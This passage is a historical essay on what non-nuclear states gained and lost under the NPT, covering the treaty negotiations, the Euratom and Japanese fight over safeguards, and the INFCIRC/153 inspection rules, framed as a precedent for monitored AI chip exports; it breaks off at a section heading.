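# What Non-Nuclear States Gained and Lost by Accepting Nuclear Inspections, and Whether Middle Powers Would Accept Monitored AI Chips

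## What non-nuclear states promised and were promised in 1968

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons and opened their civil nuclear industries to international inspection. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state and must forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that nuclear material is not used in weapons. In return, these states received promises about technology and disarmament, and whatever reassurance they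 could take from their neighbours also renouncing nuclear weapons.

A few countries now control the supply of the most advanced AI chips, and some officials and researchers want to export them only if someone can check where they are or what they are doing. Countries that have to import these chips have good reason to look at the almost sixty years of evidence on how states fared after accepting nuclear inspections.

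### From reactor fuel to a bomb

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that serve a civil power programme can make both. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The most common power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 per cent, while bomb designers want more than 90. Enrichment plants raise the share, now mostly by spinning uranium gas in series of centrifuges. The early stages take the most effort, and according to the *NPT Briefing Book* (Simpson and Elbahtimy, 2019), getting from 0.7 to 1 per cent may take as much as getting from 10 to 90. So a country that enriches its own reactor fuel has already done much of the work for a weapon, which needs some 10 to 25 kilograms of the 90 per cent material.

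Plutonium forms in any reactor that burns uranium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, and 5 to 8 kilograms is enough for a simple nuclear device. Weapon builders prefer plutonium from fuel that has spent only two to six months in the reactor, while power companies leave fuel in longer to keep costs down. The same reactor can serve both purposes. Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956 and made both electricity and plutonium fit for weapons.

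Because the equipment looks alike, an inspector mostly checks quantities. A plant's operator declares how much uranium and plutonium came in, how much went out and how much is left. Inspectors compare these records with their own counts and measurements, and leave seals and cameras to detect movement between visits. They have no power to stop a diversion, but aim to detect one early enough for other governments to act, which is difficult at some plants. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, complained that the IAEA loses count of many bombs' worth of material every year at declared fuel-making sites. Measurement error will produce some gap of this kind at any plant handling tonnes of material, so a gap does not prove theft. It does mean that safeguards give better assurance about a reactor than about an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

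### Inspection came with the goods

In 1946 American and Soviet diplomats each proposed a plan for controlling atomic energy. The American Baruch Plan would have placed every weapon-related plant in the world under international ownership or management, while the Soviet plan would have left the plants to national governments. Neither was adopted, and American law meanwhile kept nuclear knowledge from other countries.

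The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and new uranium finds ended any hope of monopolizing the ore. In December 1953 President Eisenhower moved away from secrecy. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each give fissile material to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for peaceful use. Delegates approved the Statute of that agency, the IAEA, in New York in 1956, and it began work the next year. Under the Statute, the IAEA could inspect what it had supplied. It could inspect anything else only if a government, or the parties to a sale, asked it to, so a state that sought neither supplies nor inspection did not have to accept inspectors.

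For some years hardly any countries asked the IAEA for nuclear technology, because American officials were signing bilateral agreements that offered it with American checks, and buyers preferred to deal with Washington directly. According to Simpson and Elbahtimy, the IAEA had no chance to use its safeguarding powers until 1959, when it arranged a supply of Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor. It wrote its first general rules in 1961 and soon replaced them with a set known by its document number, INFCIRC/66. These item-specific safeguards covered a named facility or shipment, so a country could run an inspected reactor alongside an uninspected one. They still apply in states outside the NPT.

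### Who wrote the treaty

In the mid-1960s many experts assumed that any country able to build a bomb would build one. France had tested in 1960 and China in 1964, and the countries with the technical means to follow within ten years included India, Israel, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. The General Assembly had agreed on the main part of a solution in 1961, in an Irish resolution that the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later called the starting point of the negotiations. Nuclear states would keep control of their weapons and not share the know-how, and other states would neither make nor acquire nuclear weapons, with no payment offered in return.

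On 19 November 1965, the UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1965), usually known as Resolution 2028, set principles for a treaty. One was "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, so non-nuclear states now had a standard to which they could hold the drafters.

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty. Talks took place in Geneva, in a disarmament committee with five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned ones (Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden), but the American and Soviet delegates chaired it jointly and wrote the text themselves. They settled the basic prohibitions in private in late 1966 without showing the wording even to their allies. They presented a partial draft in August 1967 and a complete one in January 1968, then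 decided which of the other states' amendments to accept. The main record of those decisions is a candid history that the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency compiled for the White House, though the U.S. was itself responsible for many of the refusals.

Schrafstetter (1999), in *Die dritte Atommacht*, a study of British nuclear diplomacy, argues that the two superpowers chairing the talks wanted the treaty above all to preserve the balance of deterrence between them. The study also argues that they aimed it partly at would-be nuclear powers in their own camps.

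### Renunciation and inspection: Articles I to III

Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", because a device built to dig a canal could also destroy a city.

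These two articles leave out a good deal. American officials told their allies that the ban did not cover missiles or joint nuclear planning, and that the United States could go on stationing its own warheads on allied soil. West Germany could therefore renounce nuclear weapons while American ones remained on its territory, an arrangement that India and Brazil did not have.

The treaty does not define "manufacture" either. When Australian officials asked in 1968 how far they could go, the Americans replied that they could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material under safeguards, but that a prototype explosive would clearly break the rules. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American records, includes a May 1968 paper in which the political scientist Richard Rosecrance warned the State Department that a member could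 legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", with a peaceful programme so advanced that a bomb was a short step away. Under Article II, non-nuclear states agreed not to take that last step.

Article III sets out the inspection requirements, which departed from the item-by-item system. A non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether or not the material was imported. No party, including the nuclear-weapon states, may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards. The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection of their own plants. Sweden proposed that they accept it gradually, and India wanted international controls on all states, but Soviet negotiators refused to allow inspectors on their territory and the chairmen did not pursue either idea. West European governments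 fought hardest over the extent of the inspectors' powers, and got much of what they wanted in the following years.

### Peaceful use: Articles IV and V

The non-nuclear states insisted from the start that the treaty must not hold back their civil industries. The first draft of Article IV, a short Soviet text of May 1967, preserved every party's "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a right to share in the exchange of information, but it contained nothing about hardware or fuel.

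Italy asked for the most. In August 1967 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers sell fissile material to non-nuclear states below the world price and pay part of the proceeds into a UN fund for developing countries. The American negotiators thought this "too high a price to pay", and the Soviet negotiators also disliked it. Early in 1968 Italy proposed an amendment guaranteeing all parties a right to obtain fissile material. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, replied that the existing wording covered supply. In May Malta's ambassador took up the Italian idea in New York, but American diplomats persuaded him not to press it.

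Mexico had more success. It had already shaped one revision of the article in 1967, and in May 1968 it circulated more amendments to the other Latin American delegations. Officials in Washington feared that considering any of them would invite many more. When an American delegate made a similar argument, a Chilean delegate accused him of making "arguments of authority". The chairmen eventually made some concessions. In the final text, all parties "undertake to facilitate" the exchange of equipment and materials as well as information, and those able to do so must help develop peaceful uses of nuclear energy elsewhere, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

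This wording is a gain on the 1967 draft, but it still obliges no particular state to sell anything to any other. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, argues that the vagueness was deliberate. He says that Article IV recognises a right states already had, and that the United States made clear at the time that the undertaking would not override its export policy or compel any supplier. Developing countries have long read the same words as a claim to full access, including enrichment and reprocessing. Goodman, a retired State Department official, treats American statements from the talks as authoritative because the United States co-wrote the text, a rule that favours the American reading. But the rejected amendments support him, because Italy and Malta would not have needed to ask for guaranteed supply if the text had already provided it.

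Article V concerns peaceful nuclear explosions, which many governments in the 1960s expected to use for canals and mines. Non-nuclear-weapon states could not own the devices, so the nuclear powers promised to make the benefits available to them at a charge that was "as low as possible" and excluded research and development. No state ever applied for the service, Sokolski notes, because cleaning up the radioactive debris would have cost more than using ordinary explosives.

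### Disarmament: Article VI

The draft treaty of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as an intention. Most non-nuclear governments wanted a commitment in the body of the treaty, and several wanted a list of specific measures. India asked for a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons. Brazil proposed an obligation to negotiate a nuclear disarmament treaty as soon as possible and to pass the savings to developing countries through a UN fund. Spain wanted an obligation to destroy weapons, and West Germany wanted the preamble to name specific measures. Sweden publicly called for parallel talks on a test ban and a production halt, then privately told the Americans that the treaty need not wait for either.

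Mexico proposed a separate article on negotiations, and that form survived. The chairmen removed the draft's mention of a comprehensive test ban, leaving an undertaking to "pursue negotiations in good faith". In early 1968, Swedish amendments added an explicit mention of nuclear disarmament to the article and a reminder of the test ban to the preamble. Mexico made a last attempt in May, asking for negotiations to halt the "manufacture and perfection" of nuclear weapons. The State Department called this impractical because checking it would mean "standing guard over every weapon". In the same weeks, the Americans refused a Soviet proposal for an obligation to negotiate a complete prohibition of nuclear weapons, and the Soviets refused an American proposal to mention limits on strategic missiles.

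Article VI sets no deadline and names no specific measures. It calls for negotiations on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. NTI, an American non-profit group, points out in its commentary on the treaty that every party must negotiate but none is required to conclude the negotiations.

### Duration and exit: Article X

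Early in 1967, Italy and Japan asked that parties have the right to withdraw from the treaty if the nuclear powers had made no progress on disarmament within five years. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Italian ambassador that Moscow would never agree, and added that Italy seemed to be rejecting the whole idea of non-proliferation. Italy then sought a fixed term of 15 or 20 years, and West Germany and Japan also objected strongly to unlimited duration.

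As a compromise, the United States proposed a conference after 25 years to decide the treaty's future. The Soviet negotiators accepted this in January 1968 but struck out a clause that would have let each party denounce the treaty after the conference. The parties could vote by majority to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods, but not to let it lapse. (In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.) West Germany, Romania and Spain also wanted automatic review conferences every five years, but the treaty guaranteed only the first, with later ones held only if a majority asked.

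A party may withdraw at three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council. Brazil and Romania tried to simplify the withdrawal procedure and failed. Each state judges for itself whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy, so a government could in principle cite an arms race as its reason. But no clause releases a state from its obligations if the nuclear powers are slow to disarm. The non-nuclear states' only scheduled chance to bargain over how long the treaty would last was 25 years away.

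### Security assurances outside the treaty

States that gave up nuclear weapons wanted to know what would happen if someone used or threatened to use such weapons against them. One answer would have been a promise not to attack them with nuclear weapons, but nobody gave one. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had offered to spare non-nuclear states with no nuclear weapons on their territory, which the Americans would not accept because it left out West Germany. The American formula would have protected any non-nuclear party to the treaty unless it joined an attack assisted by a nuclear power. The Soviets rejected this because it covered West Germany. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked the idea of any such promise, fearing it would set a precedent for further limits on their options.

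The other answer was a promise to help the victim, set out in Security Council Resolution 255 of 19 June 1968. The Council recognised that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear-weapon state would require immediate action under the UN Charter, above all by its nuclear-armed permanent members, and it welcomed American, British and Soviet declarations to that effect. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency itself concluded that the resolution and declarations, as drafted, "added nothing to existing obligations under the U.N. Charter". Any permanent member could still veto action. Rusk had told his Soviet counterpart a year earlier that he wanted to go no further because a firm guarantee might mean nuclear war with the Soviet Union if Moscow backed China against India, and he did not care to risk that to get India's signature. Ten members voted for the resolution, while Algeria, Brazil,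 France, India and Pakistan abstained.

The great powers therefore gave very little protection to a non-nuclear state without a nuclear ally. Any security such a state gained from the treaty had to come from its neighbours signing it too.

### Why India and Brazil refused

India was reluctant to give up the option of building nuclear weapons because of its neighbours. China had tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a thermonuclear device in 1967. In December 1967 the Canadian high commissioner warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that if India stayed out of the treaty, his parliament would probably demand a review of Canada's economic aid and nuclear cooperation. According to an American embassy report in the National Security Archive's collection, Gandhi replied that with China behind her and Pakistan close by, she saw "no alternative but to keep open her option" on nuclear weapons. Her foreign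 secretary added that India would not give up any of its hard-won independence.

Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, gave the Americans different reasons in April 1968. He wanted a freeze on the superpowers' arsenals and guarantees against threats as well as attacks. He also said that either every country should have the right to build peaceful nuclear explosives or none should. Sarabhai opposed an Indian explosive programme, so his complaint about unequal treatment was probably not a cover for wanting a bomb. A cabinet committee decided against signing later that month, and the American agency attributed the decision to internal politics. Both explanations could be true. Since nobody met Sarabhai's conditions, it is unknown whether meeting them would have persuaded India to sign.

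Brazil had no nuclear power next door, and its objections were about technology and sovereignty. Its foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, told a UN trade conference in February 1968 that the superpowers were trying to deny developing countries an autonomous technology. Brazil wanted to build its own peaceful explosives and proposed amendments to Articles I and II that would have allowed it to. American officials replied that this would create a loophole in the treaty, and they were right about the physics. The Brazilian ambassador called the treaty a "technological freeze for 25 years". Magalhães Pinto assured Rusk that Brazil would not campaign against the treaty, and Brazil abstained in the General Assembly.

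Each refusal led to others. Pakistan would not sign without India, and American and Soviet diplomats expected Argentina and Chile to hold back as long as Brazil did.

### One bargain, or a ban with promises attached

Diplomats often call the NPT a "grand bargain", in which the non-nuclear states gave up nuclear weapons in return for promises of nuclear technology and disarmament. Others see it as a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, with the promises secondary to that purpose and limited by it. The two views lead to different conclusions about what should happen when a promise is not kept.

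Those who see the treaty as a bargain can cite the "acceptable balance" in Resolution 2028 and the treaty's text. Articles IV and VI contain undertakings in the body of the treaty, and Article III requires inspections to comply with Article IV and avoid hampering economic development. At the signing ceremony, President Johnson listed the peaceful benefits and the commitment to move toward disarmament as purposes of the treaty, alongside stopping proliferation.

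The voting record is even better evidence. On 13 May 1968 the American and Soviet delegations found that only 60 to 80 delegations would support their resolution as it stood, and it had no Latin American sponsor. They decided to offer what the agency's history calls "cosmetic changes", including better wording for Article IV. Thirteen Latin American states then joined as sponsors, and on 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The concessions won consent, even though the two delegations thought they were giving away little of substance.

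Sokolski argues that non-proliferation comes first under the treaty. The right in Article IV holds only "in conformity with" Articles I and II, and he argues that this also requires meeting the safeguards in Article III. In his view, a technology should not count as peaceful if inspectors cannot detect its misuse in time, and he puts fuel-making plants in that category. His precedent is Article V, which promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, a promise that quietly lapsed once the explosions proved costly and dangerous. The analogy is weak because nobody wanted the explosions, whereas several countries make nuclear fuel and intend to continue. American officials also told other governments during the talks, and the Senate in 1968, that the treaty permitted enrichment under safeguards. Sokolski concedes that most foreign ministries, including those of the United States and Iran,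 read Article IV more broadly than he does.

The text does favour his side on one point. Nothing in the treaty makes the renunciation or the inspections conditional on progress in disarmament, and the negotiators rejected the Italian and Japanese proposal that came closest to doing so. A government that feels cheated under Article VI can complain at a review conference, but it must still accept inspections unless it leaves the treaty.

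### Five headings of gain and loss

A non-nuclear state could gain or lose in five ways by joining the treaty, and governments had raised all five by the summer of 1968.

Access to technology means reactors, fuel, training and medical isotopes that a state would otherwise have got later or not at all. Such assistance was still small in 1968, when the IAEA spent $2.5 million on it, by Goodman's figures. The security a state gains from its neighbours' restraint depends entirely on who else signs. Nigeria disliked several provisions but concluded that African states should join to keep the continent free of nuclear weapons. Pakistan had no comparable reason to join because India remained outside the treaty.

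Inspections could disrupt industry, and inspectors could take trade secrets home. Japanese officials told the Americans in 1967 that the existing IAEA system was too intrusive for their industry. States that depended on foreign suppliers also risked losing fuel or parts. Belgium asked in 1968 whether American and British fuel would keep coming if Western Europe's talks with the IAEA on inspection broke down, and the Americans replied that such a failure was a "largely theoretical possibility".

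Unequal status is the hardest to measure, and it troubled people in Italy, a NATO member, as well as in non-aligned states. In July 1968 American intelligence analysts reported that some influential Italians thought permanently giving up nuclear weapons meant permanent "second class" standing for their country and its people.

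## How industrial states limited inspection before they ratified, 1967–1977

In 1967 Italy and Japan failed to win a right to leave the treaty if disarmament stalled, but they and West Germany did much better on inspection. All three had enough industry to build nuclear weapons, so a treaty without them would have done little to stop proliferation, and each could delay ratification until it had seen the inspection rules. Their diplomats used this leverage to negotiate first the wording of Article III and then, in 1970 and 1971, the model agreement that sets out what an inspector may do.

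### Spies, Soviet inspectors and Euratom

West German officials feared that inspection would let communist governments spy on their plants or interfere in their industry, for example if the IAEA sent a Soviet inspector. Adrian Fisher passed this worry on to Secretary of State Dean Rusk in March 1967, in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. Myron Kratzer, an American atomic energy official just back from talks in Bonn, thought this was easily settled, because the IAEA's rules already allowed a country to turn down Soviet inspectors. Washington would only have to confirm this in writing and promise to support Bonn if anyone challenged a refusal.

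Bonn also made demands that had little to do with inspections. It asked for a treaty guaranteeing supplies of American nuclear fuel, security guarantees beyond those of NATO, and a veto over the use of American nuclear weapons on German soil. A draft memorandum to President Johnson, which Fisher enclosed, proposed talks on fuel (though not a treaty) and a veto arrangement like those some other allies had, but no new security guarantees. The drafters thought these concessions might be "strong inducements" for West Germany to support the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

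The hardest problem was Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had its own inspectors. Its members in 1967 were West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. According to a once-secret history by the U.S. disarmament agency (U.S. Department of State, 2018), the American negotiator William Foster told the Soviet delegation that Euratom legally owned all the civil fissionable material in its member countries, and that four of its facilities were closed even to officials of the host country unless Euratom agreed. Soviet diplomats replied that allies checking one another amounted to "self-inspection".

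Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, a doctoral thesis that draws on the IAEA's committee records, lists Euratom members' reasons for keeping its inspection system. The members considered it more accurate than the IAEA's, wanted to keep Eastern spies out, and saw it as part of European integration. It also covered the nuclear industry of France, which did not intend to sign the NPT and, as a nuclear-weapon state, would not have faced inspection under it anyway. If Euratom broke up, France would escape inspection altogether while the IAEA inspected its neighbours. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, warned the Americans that nuclear investment would then move to France, but they doubted it.

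Japan had no regional inspectorate to shield it from direct IAEA inspection. Its ambassador in Geneva said Japanese companies feared the treaty would lock in the IAEA rules they already disliked and let Soviet officials demand inspection of every plant. He wanted the treaty to state only that inspectors would check the flow of materials.

### The argument over Article III

On 1 September 1967 the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, offered a compromise text. It allowed non-nuclear states to conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which would let Euratom negotiate for its members without being named in the treaty. The text limited the purpose of safeguards to verifying that states kept their promises under the treaty, and it gave states about two years to reach an agreement. But it extended safeguards to facilities as well as materials.

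The Americans thought this draft was about the best they could get, but their allies disagreed. West Germany objected to the wording on facilities. It said Euratom would be able to discuss only how the IAEA applied its own safeguards, but West Germany wanted the IAEA to verify Euratom's safeguards instead. Italy wanted five years instead of two and saw a "guillotine" in the draft, meaning that IAEA inspection would begin automatically if the talks with Euratom failed. Gaja added that the Italian constitution prohibited treaties that imposed obligations without adequate compensation.

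France's foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, then told the American ambassador that Euratom could not act without France and that France would not take part. If this was true, the right to negotiate through Euratom was useless. The United States considered asking West Germany to persuade the French, but its ambassador in Bonn, George McGhee, advised against it. He wrote that the Germans blamed the Americans for the problem and would expect them to solve it.

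In October the Euratom states announced their terms, which Ozga summarises. A satisfactory arrangement between Euratom and the IAEA had to come before the treaty. Controls would apply to materials, not facilities, the IAEA would verify Euratom's work instead of inspecting directly, and supplies of nuclear material would continue until the two organisations had agreed.

### What Johnson offered and what he left out

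Under the treaty, a West German fuel company would have inspectors in its plant but an American competitor would not. The draft memorandum of March 1967 had already suggested addressing this by inviting the IAEA into American civil plants as well. Johnson made the offer public on 2 December 1967, the 25th anniversary of the first controlled chain reaction. He said that once safeguards were in force under the treaty, the IAEA could apply them to all government and private nuclear activities in the United States, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". According to *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the offer covered more than 80 reactors and left out six, all at military establishments. Britain made a matching offer.

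This met a condition that at least one ally had set. In September, Canada's representative at NATO had said that his country would reconsider its objection to discriminatory safeguards if the United States and Britain publicly agreed to accept inspection of their own civil plants. The first official reactions in Bonn and Rome were very favourable.

Johnson said that he was asking no country to accept safeguards that the United States was unwilling to accept. This was true of power stations, but the United States could legally make nuclear weapons, so inspectors at its civil reactors could not catch it breaking Article II. The offer subjected American companies to some of the inconvenience of inspection but did not restrain the American weapons programme. It was also voluntary. The agreement that implemented it, which entered into force in December 1980, 13 years after the speech, let Washington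 alone decide which plants were eligible, and the IAEA chose among those. The Soviet Union made no such offer in 1967.

The offer also did nothing for Euratom. When the NATO allies met on 6 December, they had three versions of Article III to consider, and Italy could not support any of them. The West German ambassador, Wilhelm Grewe, preferred an American text of 2 November but wanted political assurances with it, including one that the United States would take account of progress in the Euratom–IAEA talks before ratifying the treaty.

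The treaty nearly lost its inspection clause because of the delay. Philip Farley, a State Department official, proposed replacing Article III with a statement that safeguards were desirable. He argued that the article gave only "marginal additional assurance", because it covered declared facilities and would not work against deliberate secret activity. The disarmament agency disagreed, arguing that non-nuclear states needed to know that their rivals were keeping their promises, and that only safeguards on Israel's facilities would remove Egypt's suspicions. Rusk's policy planning chief, Henry Owen, wanted to seek agreement until 15 January and, if that failed, adopt Farley's proposal.

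The co-chairmen reached agreement, and the draft of 18 January 1968 contained an Article III close to Roshchin's. It kept the phrase "together with other States" and dropped the sentence extending safeguards to facilities. The preamble endorsed the principle of safeguarding the flow of material "at certain strategic points". West Germany championed this approach, and its nuclear researchers at Karlsruhe set it out at length that May. Ozga reports that Soviet negotiators first opposed the approach, then accepted it once they were convinced that West Germany would not join otherwise.

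### Signing with conditions

West Germany's signature was still uncertain after the agreement on Article III. In April 1968 McGhee reported that the treaty had no clear majority in the Bundestag. The Social Democrats supported it and the Bavarian Christian Social Union opposed it, which left the decision to the Christian Democrats. They feared that the treaty would harm European unification and let Moscow meddle in West German affairs. East Germany had offered to accept safeguards if it could join the IAEA, but Bonn told Washington that it would rather have East Germany uninspected than see it become a member.

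West Germany signed on 28 November 1969, under the new government of the Social Democrat Willy Brandt, and set conditions for ratifying. Before it would ratify, Euratom and the IAEA had to conclude an agreement that was based on verification of Euratom's own system and left Euratom's political, scientific and economic tasks unaffected. West Germany also required that inspectors follow the flow of material at strategic points and that the costs not fall unfairly on non-nuclear states. The other Euratom signatories also declared that safeguards must leave their rights and obligations within the Community intact, according to the preamble to the later Euratom agreement, as copied in the contract library Law Insider. Japan signed in February 1970.

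The treaty entered into force in March 1970 without any of these states. The IAEA now had to write inspection rules for countries that had joined, knowing that the countries with the most to inspect were waiting to see the result.

### Eighty-two sessions in Vienna

The IAEA's Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee in April 1970. *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016) reports that representatives of about 50 member states held 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971. Werner Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna, described the main interests as he saw them in *Safeguards* (1971), a collection of participants' accounts in the IAEA's own bulletin. States that had ratified and had little nuclear industry wanted a quick result and would have accepted the existing rules. States with large industries had made ratification depend on better rules, and those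 outside Euratom wanted the same treatment as its members. States that had not signed, along with some developing countries that had, mainly wanted to avoid paying.

The outcome was the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It is the model for the comprehensive safeguards agreement that every non-nuclear member of the NPT must conclude. The Board approved it in April 1971.

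### What an inspector may see

The model agreement still based inspection on comparing records with measurements. It divides a plant into one or more material balance areas, each with its own accounts. Any difference between the accounts and the material present counts as "material unaccounted for", and the IAEA must report the amount and its margin of error.

Inspectors check the accounts at strategic points, which are places where material can be measured or tracked with seals and cameras. The IAEA and the state agree on these points after the IAEA has examined the plant's design. In routine inspections, inspectors may visit only these points and look at the records. If a step in the process involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a separate balance area around it, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without watching the step itself. These limits suited companies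 that wanted to protect their manufacturing methods, but they also meant that routine inspectors had no right to enter other rooms in the building or visit a site where the state had declared no material.

Paragraph 8 limits the information that the IAEA may require to the minimum it needs. A state can insist that inspectors study especially sensitive drawings on its own premises and leave them there. Italy went further and proposed leaving blueprints out of the design information, and West Germany wanted to end routine access to operating reports. The committee rejected the more extreme ideas but, as Ozga shows, also refused to let the IAEA use all available information about the quantity and location of a country's nuclear material. Australia's delegate warned that one state might feed the IAEA false reports about a neighbour and set off what would amount to a police investigation.

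The confidentiality rule bars the IAEA from sharing what it learns with any state, organisation or person. It can give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it for safeguards, but only as much as necessary. It may publish summary figures only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

The worry about Soviet inspectors led to a rule that a state must consent to each inspector. The IAEA proposes each one by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If it refuses, the IAEA must propose someone else. The state need not give a reason for refusing any one person, but if it keeps refusing, its case can go to the Board. It may also have its own officials accompany inspectors, as long as they do not cause delay.

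Every state must keep a national system of accounts for its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies that system's findings. Japan and Australia pressed for this arrangement. It spared plants from doing their accounts twice. According to Ungerer, it also narrowed the difference between Euratom members and other states, because a country outside Euratom could put its national system between the IAEA and its plants. The IAEA still has the right to take its own measurements, but a state with good accounts can expect fewer inspections.

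### Where safeguards begin and who pays

The committee also had to decide at what stage uranium becomes subject to inspection. Mills turn ore into a concentrate, which other plants purify for use in fuel or for enrichment. The United States and the IAEA's staff wanted safeguards to begin at the concentrate. South Africa, a large uranium producer that had not signed the treaty, flatly refused. Under the compromise, mining and ore processing are exempt, and full safeguards begin only when the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Before that stage, a state reports only its exports and imports, except those meant for non-nuclear purposes.

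Ungerer pointed out that this helped countries whose only nuclear business was mining. It also left the IAEA without a full account of a country's domestic uranium production, which is useful to know if the country might be running an undeclared plant.

Delegates considered three ways to pay for inspection. The inspected state could bear the cost as part of the price of nuclear energy. The nuclear-weapon states could pay, since they gained most from the treaty, or the IAEA could pay out of its regular budget, to which all members contribute. The committee chose the regular budget, with a formula that in practice held poorer members' payments for safeguards at their 1971 level. Richer members would cover most of the growth in costs, which everyone expected to be large. Under the model agreement, the inspected state and the IAEA each bear their own expenses, except that the IAEA pays for any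 extra measurements its inspectors request.

This was a cheap way to gain the support of countries that had no reactors to inspect and saw little reason to subsidise inspections in West Germany. But safeguards now competed for money with technical assistance, which most developing members cared about more. Ozga notes that the safeguards budget became tied to the size of the promotional budget, and considers this a lasting handicap.

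Another exception, unrelated to trade secrets, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not ban, which in practice means fuel for naval reactors. The state must tell the IAEA how much material is involved and promise not to use it in explosives while it is outside safeguards, but the IAEA has no right to inspect the ship.

### How many days of inspection

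The industrial states also wanted to know in advance how much inspection they were agreeing to. Paragraph 80 of the model agreement gives them a formula based on the effective kilogram, a unit that weights material by its usefulness for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the figure is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of reactor fuel at 3 per cent comes to 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.9 effective kilograms.

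In the formula, E is the greater of the amount of material in the plant and the amount that passes through it in a year, measured in effective kilograms. A man-day is one inspector at the plant for up to eight hours, and a man-year is 300 man-days.

| Type of plant | Maximum routine inspection per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | One sixth of a man-year (50 man-days) | Same for any size |
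| Other plant with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √E man-days; this ceiling is never below 450 | 400 kg of plutonium: 600 man-days |
| Any other plant | One third of a man-year plus 0.4 × E (100 + 0.4E man-days) | 500 tonnes of uranium at 3 per cent: 280 man-days |

These ceilings apply to plants with more than five effective kilograms. Smaller ones get at most one routine inspection a year.

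For a plutonium plant with E = 400, the ceiling is 30 × √400 = 600 man-days a year, or two man-years, which allows two inspectors to be present on 300 days of the year. If the plant grows to four times the size, 1,600 kilograms, the ceiling only doubles to 1,200 man-days, so inspectors have half as much time for each kilogram of plutonium. The possible loss, however, grows in proportion to the plant. An error of 1 per cent in the accounts is 4 kilograms at the smaller plant, slightly less than a simple bomb requires, and 16 kilograms at the larger one, enough for two or three bombs.

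The IAEA must not treat these figures as a target. The model agreement requires it to keep the number, length and intensity of inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. It must normally give 24 hours' notice before a routine visit to a plant with more highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may also make some routine visits unannounced. Japan tried to have unannounced visits abolished and to prevent the IAEA from installing its own instruments, but failed on both.

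If the IAEA thinks a state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, with more days or access to other places than a routine inspection allows. But it has to consult the state first and obtain its agreement. A dispute can go to arbitration, unless the Board decides the matter is urgent and calls on the state to act without delay.

### How Bonn and Tokyo judged the result

Ungerer wrote that the industrial states' fear of discrimination had gone "to a large extent", and would disappear entirely once the American and British offers had taken effect and everyone had seen how the IAEA behaved in practice. He said the guarantees against undue interference mattered most to countries with large nuclear industries, and he listed them, beginning with the strategic points and the ceilings. He thought several countries might never have ratified the treaty if the committee had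 failed.

Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing in the same collection as Ungerer, said that after "ten tedious months" the delegates had a document that was "almost consistent, somewhat reasonable". He wanted safeguards to rely on statistics and instruments, with only a small role for inspectors, and insisted above all on complete equality of treatment. He was pleased that most of his principles had survived, but noticed that delegates did not always agree on what their text meant. He thought that with more time they might have written the paragraphs on inspection frequency differently. Each state still had to settle a great deal with the IAEA in further arrangements.

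Both men were judging a text their own governments had helped write. The Soviet and British contributors to the collection also praised the text, which suggests that the superpowers did not feel they had conceded much.

### Euratom first, then Japan

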